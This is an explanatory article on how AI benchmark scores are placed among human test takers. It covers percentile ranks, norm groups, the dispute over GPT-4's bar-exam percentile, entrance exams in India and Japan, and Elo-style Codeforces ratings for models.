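# Human Comparisons as Measures of AI Ability: Percentiles, Grade Levels and "PhD-Level" Claims

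## How a score is placed among people

People often describe the ability of artificial intelligence (AI) systems by comparing them with people. A company announces that its model scored in the top tenth of candidates on a professional exam, a teacher remarks that a chatbot writes like a ninth-grader, and an advertiser promises "PhD-level" help. Each of these is a placement, a statement that puts a machine's score at some position among people. The machines are mostly large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and answer written questions. Recent ones can also read images.

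Comparing a score with human performance helps readers interpret it. A score of 62% on an unfamiliar test means little to most readers, but they have a fair idea of what a school-leaver or a doctor can do. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, add that human references bear on which human tasks a machine could take over and help inform policymakers and the public about risks. They also think the term "human level" often misleads, because the humans behind it are frequently whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowdworkers.

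A complete placement specifies four things: the test, the reference population (the people with whom the score is compared), the conditions under which the machine and the people worked, and the statistic that turns a score into a position. The phrase "PhD level" specifies none of them. One common basis for the phrase is GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions on which, as Romero and colleagues report, experts in the relevant field average about 70% and the best models 85–88%. This comparison has a test, a population and a statistic (the difference between two average scores), but to judge it a reader would also want to know how long the experts had and what they could look up.

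Comparisons with school grades also need to specify the test conditions, which can change a score considerably. In *LiveK12Bench* (2026), a benchmark of high-school exam questions, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 88.3 when it received the questions as text, with pictures where necessary, and 60.0 when it received them only as images, which is closer to what a pupil sees in an exam. Either score could be reported as "high-school level". Grade equivalents, which express a score as the grade whose typical pupil obtains it, have other problems. The best-known dispute over percentiles, about GPT-4 and the American bar exam in 2023, was largely about which population to compare the model with.

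### Norm-referenced and criterion-referenced results

Educational testing distinguishes norm-referenced results, which report standing relative to other test takers, from criterion-referenced results, which report what the test taker can do, whatever others score. "Parks better than 70% of learner drivers" is norm-referenced, while "can park in a six-metre space without touching the kerb" is criterion-referenced. The reference population is called the norm group, which New Learning Online's *Popham on the Types of Test* describes as the people who took the same examination earlier.

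The distinction goes back to a 1963 article in *American Psychologist* by the psychologist Robert Glaser. During the Second World War, Glaser had tested bomber-crew trainees with methods designed chiefly to compare them with one another. According to ASCD, an American association of educators, he later asked whether such methods suited instruction that worked. When nearly every trainee learns to do the job, ranking them does little to show whether any of them can do it. In *Criterion-Referenced Measurement*, Dziuban and Vickery (1973) describe the alternative as measuring a person against a standard of performance that the tester has set beforehand. *Setting Standards* points out that the original idea was to describe what students know or have accomplished, which does not require a pass mark. The name has caused some confusion because "criterion" suggests one.

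Medals at the International Olympiad on Astronomy and Astrophysics are a clear example of norm-referenced scoring. Gold goes to students who score above 160% of the median, so the gold line is 80 points when the median is 50 and 48 points when the median is 30. *Large Language Models Achieve Gold Medal Performance* (2025) applied this rule to the written exams, leaving out the observation exam, and found that every model it tested ranked among the top 12 of some 200–300 participants in 2022, 2024 and 2025. These rankings show how the models compare with the entrants, but judging how much astronomy the models can do requires looking at the questions.

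*Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested four models on 433 questions from the 2024 and 2025 entrance exams in electrical and computer engineering. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 79–80% correctly. The study includes no statistics on the human examinees. Without that norm group, the scores describe performance on those questions but cannot be placed among people's scores. They do not show that either model would have won a doctoral place, let alone that it has the abilities of someone who has finished a doctorate.

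Many scores can be read both as a share of the available points and as a placement among people. *ScienceArena* (2026) gives Gemini 3.1 Pro 48.95 out of 60 points on the 2025 International Chemistry Olympiad. That is 82% of the points, and it places the model well above the gold threshold but below the human winner, who scored 57.1.

### From a score to a percentile

The percentile rank of a score is the percentage of the reference population that scores below it:

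percentile rank of x = 100 × (number of people scoring below x) ÷ (number of people in the reference population)

Some testers also count half of the people who score exactly x, which matters only when many people tie. According to JEE (Advanced) (2026), 179,694 candidates sat both papers of the 2026 JEE Advanced, India's entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, and the candidate at rank 77 scored 280 of 360 marks. Ignoring ties, 179,617 candidates ranked lower, so the percentile rank is 100 × 179,617 ÷ 179,694, or about 99.96. The same candidate earned 78% of the marks, which is a different quantity from the percentile rank, although both run from 0 to 100.

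Often nobody has the full list of scores, only a mean and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the mean). If the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, these two numbers are enough. The first step is to compute the z-score:

z = (score − mean) ÷ standard deviation

The second method is to look up the share of a normal curve that lies below z, the score's distance from the mean in standard deviations. Suppose a test has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. A score of 650 gives z = (650 − 500) ÷ 100 = 1.5, and 93.3% of a normal curve lies below 1.5, so the score is at about the 93rd percentile. Another 100 points, to z = 2.5, would add only six percentile points, because percentiles are unequally spaced along the scale of scores.

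These placements all assume that scores follow a bell curve, and real exams can depart from it badly. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (Arora, Singh and Mausam, 2023) gives two points on the JEE Advanced distribution for 2023: roughly 97 marks for the top 10% of candidates and 70 for the top 20%. The normal curve through those points has a mean of about 18 and a standard deviation of about 61. Among 179,694 candidates, it would predict about two scores above 280. In 2026, the candidate who scored 280 ranked behind 76 others. Papers vary in difficulty from year to year, but hardly by enough to explain such a gap. The real distribution has a much longer upper tail, which is where people now want to place machines.

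Using the actual candidates' results is safer. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) does this for the exam that allocates specialist training posts to doctors in Spain. It scores several openly available models by the exam's own rules, which deduct points for wrong answers, and then finds their ranks from the curves that link score to rank among the real candidates of 2023 and 2024. On the 2024 curve, the three larger models rank between about 600 and 1,400, which would have been high enough for a post in plastic surgery or ophthalmology. The study gives a model's score on any single exam a margin of roughly 16 points either way, so a model such as Google's Gemma-3-27B, which averaged 131.3, has a range of possible ranks.

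### High rank without mastery

JEE Advanced also shows how much rank and mastery can differ. In their 2023 study, Arora and colleagues tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on that year's exam, which was so recent that it was almost certainly not in the model's training data. They used the 65 questions that needed no picture and left out the other 37. A wrong answer to a multiple-choice question loses one or two marks, so a good candidate has to know when to leave a question blank. When the researchers told GPT-4 the marking scheme and said it could skip questions, its total on multiple-choice questions from eight years of papers fell from 308 to 198 out of 1,074. They therefore had GPT-4 answer each question eight times and, where several options could be correct, kept an option only if enough of the eight answers included it.

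By this method GPT-4 earned 49 of 229 marks, which scales to 77 of 360, or 21%, on the full paper. That placed it between the 80th and 90th percentiles of candidates, although 21% would be a fail in most school tests. Linear interpolation between the two known points of the distribution gives a rank at about the 83rd percentile. The rank was high because the exam is very hard for nearly everyone who sits it. For example, Amar Ujala's *जेईई एडवांस* (2026) reports that 209 of about 180,000 candidates earned full marks on one mathematics question in the 2026 paper.

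The projection assumes, probably generously, that GPT-4 would have done as well on the picture questions as on the others. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* found that even much later models scored much lower on questions with figures. The reference population, however, makes the percentile lower than it would be in a broader group, since candidates reach JEE Advanced only by doing well in an earlier exam. If a million people sat that first stage and those eliminated would all have scored lower, the 80th percentile of JEE Advanced would correspond to about the 96th percentile of the original million.

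The GPT-4 result is out of date as a measure of AI. In *mmJEE-Eval*, Mukherjee and Ghosh (2025) tested 17 models on the 2025 exam paper, including its pictures, and applied the official marking scheme. GPT-5 scored 291 marks and the small, cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 300. The best human candidate scored 332, and the qualifying cutoff was 74. Both models achieved a high rank and a large share of the marks, and stronger models have since replaced them.

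Their exact positions are much less certain, because other testers got very different marks for the same models on the 2025 exam. ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of the Chinese company ByteDance, concludes in *Introduction to Techniques Used in Seed1.6* (2025) that Gemini 2.5 Pro and ByteDance's own model would both have made India's top ten. Outlook Business' *Google's Gemini is IIT JEE Topper, Chinese AI Model Gets 4th Rank* lists the marks. In a student's informal trial, described in NDTV's *IIT Kharagpur Student Trials ChatGPT o3 On JEE Advanced Mock Test*, OpenAI's o3 also scored far above the figure in *mmJEE-Eval*.

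| Model or candidate | Marks out of 360 (2025) | Source | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 336.2 | Outlook Business, on ByteDance's test | Images of questions, five answers sampled per question |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 254 | Mukherjee and Ghosh | Images of questions, every question answered |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 285 | Mukherjee and Ghosh | As above, but skipping answers on which repeated attempts disagreed |
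| o3 | 327 | NDTV | One student's mock test in a chat window, without web search or coding tools |
| o3 | 240 | Mukherjee and Ghosh | Images of questions, every question answered |
| Best human candidate | 332 | ByteDance Seed | Official exam |
| Tenth human candidate | 317 | ByteDance Seed | Official exam |

Depending on the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro is either ahead of every candidate in India or 63 marks short of the top ten. ByteDance had no obvious motive to inflate a competitor's score, so bias is a poor explanation for the higher figure. Differences in prompts, sampling or model version could each account for part of the 82-mark gap between the two tests. Skipping doubtful answers, as a sensible candidate would, recovers 31 of those marks.

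A reported percentile can also be wrong. Mukherjee and Ghosh place all the open models, those whose weights anyone can download, below the 50th percentile of candidates. But the best of them, Qwen3 VL 235B, scored 134 marks, or 37% of the total, far above the qualifying cutoff of 74. Only 32% of candidates qualified in 2026, and if 2025 was similar, 134 marks would beat well over two-thirds of candidates. Mukherjee and Ghosh may have treated 37% of the marks as roughly a 37th percentile. *Aryabhata 2* (Rastogi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) instead reports the share of 2025 questions that a model answers correctly, which is about 94% for GPT-5 Mini and 97% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those percentages can't be converted directly into ranks, because a candidate's total also depends on penalties and partial credit.

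Even when all four parts of a placement are sound, it supports fewer conclusions about a machine than about a person. A student who ranks near the top of JEE Advanced can almost certainly check a page of algebra for mistakes. AI systems tend to have a jagged profile, meaning that they do very well on some tasks and poorly on others that people would expect to go with them. GPT-5 solved 84% of the 1,460 questions that Mukherjee and Ghosh collected from seven years of the exam. When they asked it to find and then correct the errors in its own wrong solutions, it fixed about 5% of those solutions, although fresh attempts at the same problems often succeeded.

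## Exam ranks and the choice of comparison group

The best-known ranking of an AI system against people is GPT-4's result on the American bar exam, which OpenAI announced when it released the model on 14 March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the score as 298 out of 400, in about the top 10% of test takers. The previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, which OpenAI placed near the 10th percentile. The legal press reported GPT-4's ranking at once, in articles such as ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*.

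Most American states require lawyers to pass a bar exam, and many share one, the Uniform Bar Exam. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a 12-hour exam taken over two days. Half of the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half come from six essays and two longer tasks in which candidates draft a legal document from materials they are given. Each state sets its own pass mark, between 260 and 273 points, and 270 is the most common. Candidates have usually spent seven years in higher education, yet about one in five fails at the first attempt.

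Katz and Bommarito, both law professors, ran the test with two colleagues from the legal AI company Casetext. GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, which is worth 157 points. The researchers gave its written answers 140, for a total of 297. In a draft of the paper, *gpt 4 passes bar exam* (2024), they note in a footnote that the best-performing prompt would raise the total to 298 or higher.

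### Where the 90th percentile came from

OpenAI's report cites score distributions for many of the exams GPT-4 took, but none for the bar exam. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, does not publish percentiles. The draft by Katz and colleagues mentions only a chart "from a recent exam administration", on which GPT-4's score approached the 90th percentile.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced the figure to Illinois. Until 2019 Illinois ran its own, very similar exam and published charts that convert scores to percentiles. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

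States hold the bar exam in July and February. Most new law graduates take it in July, while many of the February candidates failed in July and are trying again. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeat takers. Repeat takers are also less likely to pass. In February 2023, 35% of them passed in Illinois, compared with 62% of first-time takers. The median score on the Illinois charts is about 264 in February and 282 in July, so a given score ranks much higher in February.

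Martínez compares several scores across four groups. For a score of 300, the closest round number to GPT-4's result, he gives these percentiles:

| Comparison group | Percentile of a score of 300 | Question that the group answers |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois candidates in February | 90th | How does the model compare with a field made up largely of repeat takers? |
| Illinois candidates in July | 70th | How does it compare with a typical candidate? |
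| First-time candidates | 64th | How does it compare with a new law graduate? |
| First-time candidates who passed | 48th | How does it compare with a newly qualified lawyer? |

The same performance therefore ranks near the top or slightly below the middle, depending on the comparison group. All four percentiles are arithmetically correct, but hardly anyone who read "top 10% of test takers" would have assumed it meant the February group.

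People who want to compare GPT-4 with practising lawyers usually look to the last row, the closest available match. The match is imperfect because the row shows how lawyers scored straight after months of preparation. Someone who has handled only tax cases for twenty years might do much worse on questions about criminal procedure. No comparison group is needed to judge whether GPT-4 would have earned a licence. Its score was above the pass mark in every state that uses the exam.

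### How Martínez estimated the percentile

No chart exists for first-time candidates, so Martínez estimated their scores with a normal curve.

First-time candidates average 143.8 points on the multiple-choice half of the exam, according to published figures. The examiners scale the written half to about the same mean and spread, so Martínez doubled 143.8 to get a mean of 287.6 for the whole exam.

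The standard deviation for first-timers is not public, but it can be worked out from a pass rate. If a known share of candidates falls below the pass mark, the normal curve gives the z-score of that mark, and the usual formula can be turned round:

standard deviation = (pass mark − mean) ÷ z-score of the pass mark

Martínez used New York, the state with the most candidates, where the pass mark is 266. His published percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 27%. GPT-4's position among first-time candidates follows:

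z = (298 − 287.6) ÷ 35 ≈ 0.30

About 62% of a normal curve lies below that point, which puts GPT-4 at the 62nd percentile.

To compare GPT-4 with those who passed, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. Out of every 100 first-time candidates, about 31 score below 270 and 69 pass. GPT-4 outscores 62 of the 100, but 31 of those failed, so it outscores only 31 of the 69 who passed. This puts it at the 45th percentile.

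Martínez's abstract gives this last figure as the 48th percentile, while his results section and its table give the 45th. The abstract probably uses the percentile for a score of 300, shown in the table above. GPT-4's reported score was 298, so the 45th percentile is correct.

A normal curve fitted the Indian entrance exam in the previous section badly in the far upper tail, but GPT-4's bar score is near the middle, where the shape of the tail matters little. The estimate also agrees with the Illinois data. Martínez reports that about 23% of July candidates nationally are repeaters, who average 16 points less than first-timers on the multiple-choice half. If they also score 16 points less on the written half, a score of 298 would beat 62% of the first-timers and about 89% of the repeaters, or 68% of the whole July field. The Illinois chart for July also gives the 68th percentile.

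The same calculation for February, with 60% repeat takers, gives about the 78th percentile. Repeat takers therefore seem to explain about half the difference between July and February. Much of the rest is probably due to February's weaker first-time takers. In Illinois in February 2023, 62% of first-time takers passed, compared with 68% of all July takers, including repeat takers.

### Multiple choice, essays and prompts

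GPT-4 did much better on the multiple-choice half, with 158 points in OpenAI's version of the result, than on the written half, with 140. Martínez's percentiles for the two halves are far apart:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

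Martínez thinks the written half is closer to what lawyers do at work, which makes the 15th percentile the figure least flattering to GPT-4 in the dispute. That figure is probably a little too low, because he calculated it by excluding everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, as if they had all failed the exam. Candidates can make up for weak essays with strong multiple-choice answers, as GPT-4 did, and Martínez himself calls the assumption implausible. If the correlation between the two halves were 0.7, for example, GPT-4's written score would be at about the 20th percentile of those who passed.

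The written score is also uncertain. Bar examiners undergo training, follow detailed grading guidelines for each essay, and first grade 30 practice essays to make sure they apply the same standard. Katz and colleagues had two members of their own team, a law professor and a practising attorney, grade GPT-4's answers by comparing them with "representative good answers" published by Maryland. Nobody outside the state's board knows what scores the published answers received. The two graders also knew they were reading a machine's work. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce the official process, but say that they graded conservatively and that outside lawyers who read samples gave the same grades or higher ones.

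Martínez considers what would happen if GPT-4's written score were nine points too high. On the written half, GPT-4 would then fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile among first-time candidates. Its total would be 289, close to the average for first-timers and still high enough to pass in every state. The grading problems therefore weaken the claim about GPT-4's rank much more than the claim that it passed.

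The multiple-choice score is better supported. Martínez ran GPT-4 on that half 50 times, and it answered 75.6% of questions correctly on average, almost exactly the original result. He then tried two other prompts. The plain one put the words "Please answer the following question" before the question. The elaborate one included the best instructions from the earlier runs and several sample questions with worked answers.

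| | Plain prompt | Elaborate prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70.9% | 79.5% |
| Approximate score out of 200 | 150 | 164 |
| Percentile among first-time candidates | 64th | 87th |
| Percentile among those who passed | 48th | 82nd |

Changing only the wording of the prompt moved the model's rank among first-time test takers by 23 percentile points. It is not obvious which prompt is fairer. Human candidates work through many sample questions before the exam, and most pay for preparation courses, so a prompt with worked examples gives the model a kind of help that they also get. But the elaborate prompt used the settings that had already scored best on the same kind of test, and a human candidate cannot take the exam several ways and keep the best method.

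### The researchers' reply

Katz and Bommarito did not accept the correction. In Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), they stand by the 90th percentile. They call it conservative because they left out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have set law students back.

Neither reason justifies the choice of February. The July chart from Illinois dates from 2018, also before the pandemic, and still puts GPT-4's score at the 68th percentile. More generous essay grades could raise the total, but GPT-4 would have needed 22 more points from the written half to reach the 90th percentile on the July chart (320 points), and about 34 more to reach it among first-time candidates (about 332 points).

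Both sides agree that any percentile is uncertain without official score distributions, and they largely agree that GPT-4 passed. The final version of the paper, published in April 2024, keeps the total score of 297 and the conclusion that GPT-4 passed by a wide margin.

Some coverage of the correction was as vague about the comparison group as the original announcement. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* adds in its headline that the model "didn't even break the 70th percentile". This is true when GPT-4 is compared with July candidates, first-timers or those who passed, but not when it is compared with the February candidates used for the original figure.

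Martínez also has a reservation that applies to every row of his table, which is that candidates need to pass but gain almost nothing from a higher score. In *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024), he compares the exam to a military fitness test that requires a seven-minute mile. Someone who can already run that fast has little reason to train for a better time. Similarly, a lawyer who scored 285 might have scored 310 with another month of study. The percentiles therefore reflect effort as well as ability, and they probably overstate the model's ability relative to that of the candidates.

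### Candidates, age groups, practitioners and crowd workers

The groups in the bar-exam dispute all consist of people who chose to become lawyers and finished law school. This self-selection lowers a model's percentile, as it does with JEE Advanced. Other common comparison groups differ from exam candidates in who belongs to them and how hard they try.

School-leaving and university entrance exams draw a much wider group, though seldom a whole age group. Around 500,000 people a year take Japan's Common Test, mainly to apply to national universities and some private ones, according to bne IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan's university entrance exams*. Japan has a little over a million 18-year-olds. If everyone who doesn't take the test would score below the median candidate, that candidate would be at about the 77th percentile of the age group.

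Brazil's national exam, the ENEM, had more than 4 million university applicants in 2024. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) compared the scores of 20 language models with those applicants' average scores. Every model beat the average in languages, humanities and natural sciences, but the weakest, GPT-4.1 Nano, fell below it in mathematics. The average of such a broad group is easy to beat, and doing so shows little more than that a model belongs somewhere in the upper half. Calculating a percentile would also require the spread of scores.

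Licensed practitioners are a much narrower group, and the most relevant one for judging whether a machine could do professional work. They are hard to measure because few people retake a licensing exam after passing it. Testers who want a practitioner baseline either use scores from when practitioners qualified, as Martínez did, or pay working professionals to take a test.

Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, are cheap and easy to recruit. But they are not selected for knowledge of the subject, and they usually have no time to prepare. They also lose little by answering carelessly, whereas a bar candidate has a career at stake. A model could beat nine in ten crowd workers on a set of legal questions and still do worse than most law graduates.

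### National entrance exams in 2026

The Tokyo company LifePrompt has tested OpenAI's models on Japan's entrance exams every year since 2024. According to bne IntelliNews, ChatGPT scored 66% on the Common Test in 2024, 91% in 2025 and 97% in 2026, in the subjects that applicants to one of the University of Tokyo's humanities programmes usually take. Bursa's *AI models outperform human candidates in Japanese university admissions* puts the estimated average of human candidates in 2026 at 58.1%, but that average covers the 15 most popular subjects, which may not exactly match those ChatGPT was tested on.

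Applicants to the University of Tokyo must also sit the university's own exam, which is far harder and which only strong students attempt. LifePrompt gave the models both stages. As Asia News Network's *ChatGPT 'passes' U. of Tokyo's entrance exam with top score* (2026) explains, teachers from Kawaijuku, a large exam-preparation school, graded the written answers. The model was GPT-5.2 Thinking, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores*, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview was close behind it in the sciences with 496 points. Tokyo Weekender notes that the human figures are the best scores among successful applicants, which the university itself released. Inquirer also gives results for Kyoto University:

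| Exam in 2026 | ChatGPT | Best successful applicant |
|---|---|---|
| University of Tokyo, Natural Sciences III | 503 of 550 | 453 |
| University of Tokyo, Humanities and Social Sciences III | 452 of 550 | 434 |
| Kyoto University, medicine | 1,176 | 1,098 |
| Kyoto University, law | 771 | 734 |

Natural Sciences III, which leads to the medical school, is widely considered the hardest programme to enter. ChatGPT scored 50 points higher than its best applicant, a far more demanding comparison than the average candidate on the Common Test. The margin in the humanities was only 18 points, so differences in grading matter more there. Preparation-school teachers graded the model, while the university's own examiners graded the applicants, and a slightly more generous standard on the written answers could account for much of the lead. As on the bar exam, strong parts could also make up for weak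 ones in the total. ChatGPT earned 90% in English but only 25% on essay questions in subjects such as world history.

The choice of comparison group affects a model's percentile much less when its score is very high. In Martínez's figures, a bar score of 300 ranges from the 48th to the 90th percentile, depending on the group. A score of 350 is at the 94th percentile among those who passed and above the 99th among February candidates. The dispute over GPT-4 was so large partly because its score was near the middle, where many candidates have similar scores and each additional point raises the percentile by about one.

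The people who take South Korea's College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT) are mostly students in their last year of school and graduates trying again. Many of the repeat takers are strong students who hope to get into a more selective course, and they tend to outscore the students still at school. They therefore make the comparison group stronger, unlike repeat takers of the February bar exam, who make that group weaker.

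Jung (2026), in *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, gave several AI tools the English reading and mathematics questions from the November 2026 exam. Claude Opus 5.5, a paid model from Anthropic, answered all 74 correctly, by its own estimate in under five minutes. The free version of Perplexity, an AI search tool, got 71 right. The free version of ChatGPT got every English question right but only 32 of the 46 mathematics questions, mostly because it marked 12 answers as unconfirmed. The trials were informal, as Jung left out the listening questions and did not standardise the settings or the use of tools. Claude also checked two answers by writing code, which candidates may not do.

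Even a strict trial could not have given Claude an exact rank. A perfect score is the test's ceiling, so the test cannot measure differences in ability among those who reach it, and the model ties with every student who also got full marks. Its percentile rank then depends on how many students tie with it. More do in an easy year, so a perfect score has a lower percentile rank than in a hard year, even though the model has done equally well.

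## Programming ratings and contest ranks

Programming contests avoid some of the problems with exams. Contestants write short programs that solve mathematical puzzles, and a judging system runs each program on hidden test cases, so lenient grading is not a concern. Almost no human entrant solves the hardest puzzles, so scores usually separate even the best people. Contest websites also publish everyone's results, so researchers can work out where a machine would have placed in a contest it never entered.

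Most researchers use Codeforces, a website that holds frequent programming contests and gives each user an Elo-type rating. The rating is estimated from contest results, and the difference between two users' ratings predicts who will do better. Arpad Elo devised the method for chess players.

### How an Elo-type rating works

If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected result against B is

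expected result of A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

Codeforces uses the difference between two users' ratings to predict the probability that one will finish above the other in a contest. The probability is 50% if their ratings are equal, 76% for a user who leads by 200 points, and 91% for one who leads by 400. Because only the difference matters, adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. Ratings are therefore norm-referenced. A rating of 2000 on Codeforces describes a position among Codeforces users and has no connection with a rating of 2000 in chess.

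OpenAI's paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) prints the formula without the "1 +". Without it, two players with equal ratings would each be certain to finish above the other, and a player with a 400-point lead would win with a probability of 10. This is almost certainly a misprint, because OpenAI checked that its method recovers the known ratings of human contestants, which the printed formula would be very unlikely to do.

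### Rating a model that never entered a contest

Codeforces restricts the use of AI in live contests, so most published ratings of AI models come from simulations. Testers choose past contests, preferably ones held after the model's training data ends, and have the model write programs for all the problems. They then calculate its score and find where it would have placed in the real standings.

DeepMind estimated a Codeforces rating for AlphaCode, an early contest-programming system. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes how the researchers updated the rating after each contest in order, as if the system had been a regular entrant. When they tested their copy of the Codeforces method on human participants, the results were within 15 points of the official ratings.

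Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeElo*, treat each contest separately. Suppose the model would have finished in place m. They look for the rating r that satisfies

m = sum, over all human entrants, of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((r − entrant's rating) ÷ 400))

Each term is the probability that one particular person finishes above the model, so the sum is the expected number of people who finish above a model with rating r. If 1,000 people rated 1500 entered and the model came 91st, each of them would need a 9.1% chance of beating it, which makes its rating 1900. Setting the sum equal to the rank counts one person too many, since only 90 people finish above 91st place. The difference matters only near the top, where it usefully prevents a first place from producing an infinite rating.

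The researchers then average the results over many contests. OpenAI instead fits one rating to all the contests together. It uses the Elo formula to calculate how likely the model's observed ranks would be at each candidate rating, given the opponents it faced, and chooses the rating that makes those ranks most likely.

Both methods need a rule for scoring speed, because Codeforces awards more points for faster solutions and a model can work on every problem at once. Quan and colleagues assume that a model submits within the first minute. OpenAI gives its model the median score of the people who solved the same problem after the same number of failed attempts, so the rating is lower than it would be if it reflected the model's real speed.

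### Ratings from problem difficulty

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, do without ranks altogether. Codeforces gives each problem a difficulty on the same scale as its users' ratings, so that a person rated 1800 has an even chance of solving a problem of difficulty 1800. If a problem has difficulty d, a model with rating r should solve it with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((d − r) ÷ 400))

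The researchers record which problems a model solves and choose the rating that best fits those results. They also assume in advance that ratings follow a bell curve, which keeps the estimate finite even if the model solves every problem.

This method corrects for the difficulty of the problems. OpenAI's o4-mini-high solved 75% of the problems that involved a technique called two pointers, but only 37% of those that involved segment trees. The segment tree problems were harder, with an average difficulty of 2629 compared with 1777, so the model's rating was higher on segment trees (2495) than on two pointers (1923).

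Rating a model by the difficulty of the problems it solves and fails removes speed from the comparison. Zheng and colleagues estimate that ratings which assume instant typing are 200–300 points too high. However, the difficulty scores are based on human results, and problems that are easy for people are not always easy for models. In OpenAI's tests, o3 failed a problem rated 2000 and solved one rated 3300. A person with o3's rating would be expected to solve the first about 98% of the time and the second about 4%.

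All three groups of researchers rated GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, though not necessarily the same version of it:

| Source | Attempts per problem | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10 | 808 | 11th |
| Quan and colleagues | 8 | 668 | 22nd |
| Zheng and colleagues | 1 | 592 | 17th |

OpenAI reported both the highest rating and the lowest percentile for the model. More attempts and different contests could explain the higher rating, but the percentile also depends on which people the model is compared with.

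### From AlphaCode to o3

AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2 generated up to a million candidate programs for each problem and selected ten to submit. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, AlphaCode 2 solved nearly twice as many problems as the original and reached the 85th percentile on Codeforces.

OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The table gives OpenAI's ratings and percentiles, along with the percentiles that the same ratings would have in the table that Quan and colleagues compiled:

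| Model | Rating | Percentile given by OpenAI | Percentile in *CodeElo*'s table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th | 31st |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd | 63rd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training for contests | 2214 | 98th | above 99th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th | above 99th |

OpenAI added that o3 would rank among the world's top 200 active participants. Together with the 99.8th percentile, this implies a reference population of roughly 100,000 people. The best of them still performed much better than o3, solving more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered.

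### Active participants and abandoned accounts

The two percentile columns differ because OpenAI compares its models with active participants, while Quan and colleagues used all the public user ratings they collected in November 2024. Zheng and colleagues compare models with "all human contestants", and their percentiles are close to those of Quan and colleagues. They put a rating of 804 in the top 70.7%, or at about the 29th percentile.

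Many people try one or two contests, do badly and never come back. Their accounts remain in a table of all users but disappear from a list of active ones. The *CodeElo* table probably includes many such accounts, since 14% of all users have ratings of 437 or lower, nearly all between about 350 and 437. New accounts start at zero, so one poor contest could easily leave a person in this range.

About 15% of users have ratings of 478 or lower. Without them, a rating of 808 would fall from the 31st percentile to (31 − 15) ÷ 85, or about the 19th, which explains roughly 12 of the 20 points between the two scales. Other weak players who have stopped competing may account for the rest.

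The two populations must differ in the middle as well, not just in abandoned accounts at the bottom. Removing those accounts would also lower o1-preview from the 63rd percentile to about the 56th, but OpenAI puts it at the 62nd. OpenAI does not define "active", so it is hard to find out how the populations differ.

GPT-4o beats one user in nine or almost one in three, depending on the population used for comparison. Neither figure describes how it compares with people in general, or even with programmers, because few programmers ever enter these contests.

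### How much one rating can vary

Quan and colleagues found that the standard deviation of a typical model's rating across contests was 300 to 500 points. A weak model that solves one more problem can move past thousands of people who solved only the same few easy ones. Averaging over 54 contests reduced the standard deviation of the final rating to about 50 points.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports results that varied extremely between contests for one Nvidia model, Nemotron-Cascade-14B-Thinking. The model performed at a level above 2600 in Codeforces Round 1015. In the top-division contest of Round 1024, it solved no problems, even with eight attempts at each, and its rating for that contest was below 1000. The first result would put it in the top 1% of users in the *CodeElo* table and the second in the lower half. Nvidia reports an average over 51 contests, which is much more reliable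 than either figure but doesn't show this variation.

A contest rank also depends on who enters. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that a later model from the same series would have come first among 17,169 entrants in a second-division contest, with a rating of only 2200 for that contest. These contests are for people rated up to about 2100. Coming first shows that a model is better than they are, but not by how much.

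Ratings also depend heavily on what the testers allow. OpenAI reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini, which could make several attempts and run code. Zheng and colleagues gave o4-mini-high one attempt and no tools, and its rating was 2116. When they tested the model at a lower reasoning setting, its rating rose from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten. Zheng and colleagues think access to tools probably explains most of the remaining gap with OpenAI's figure. Human contestants can run their programs before submitting them, so a test without tools is in this respect stricter than the real contest.

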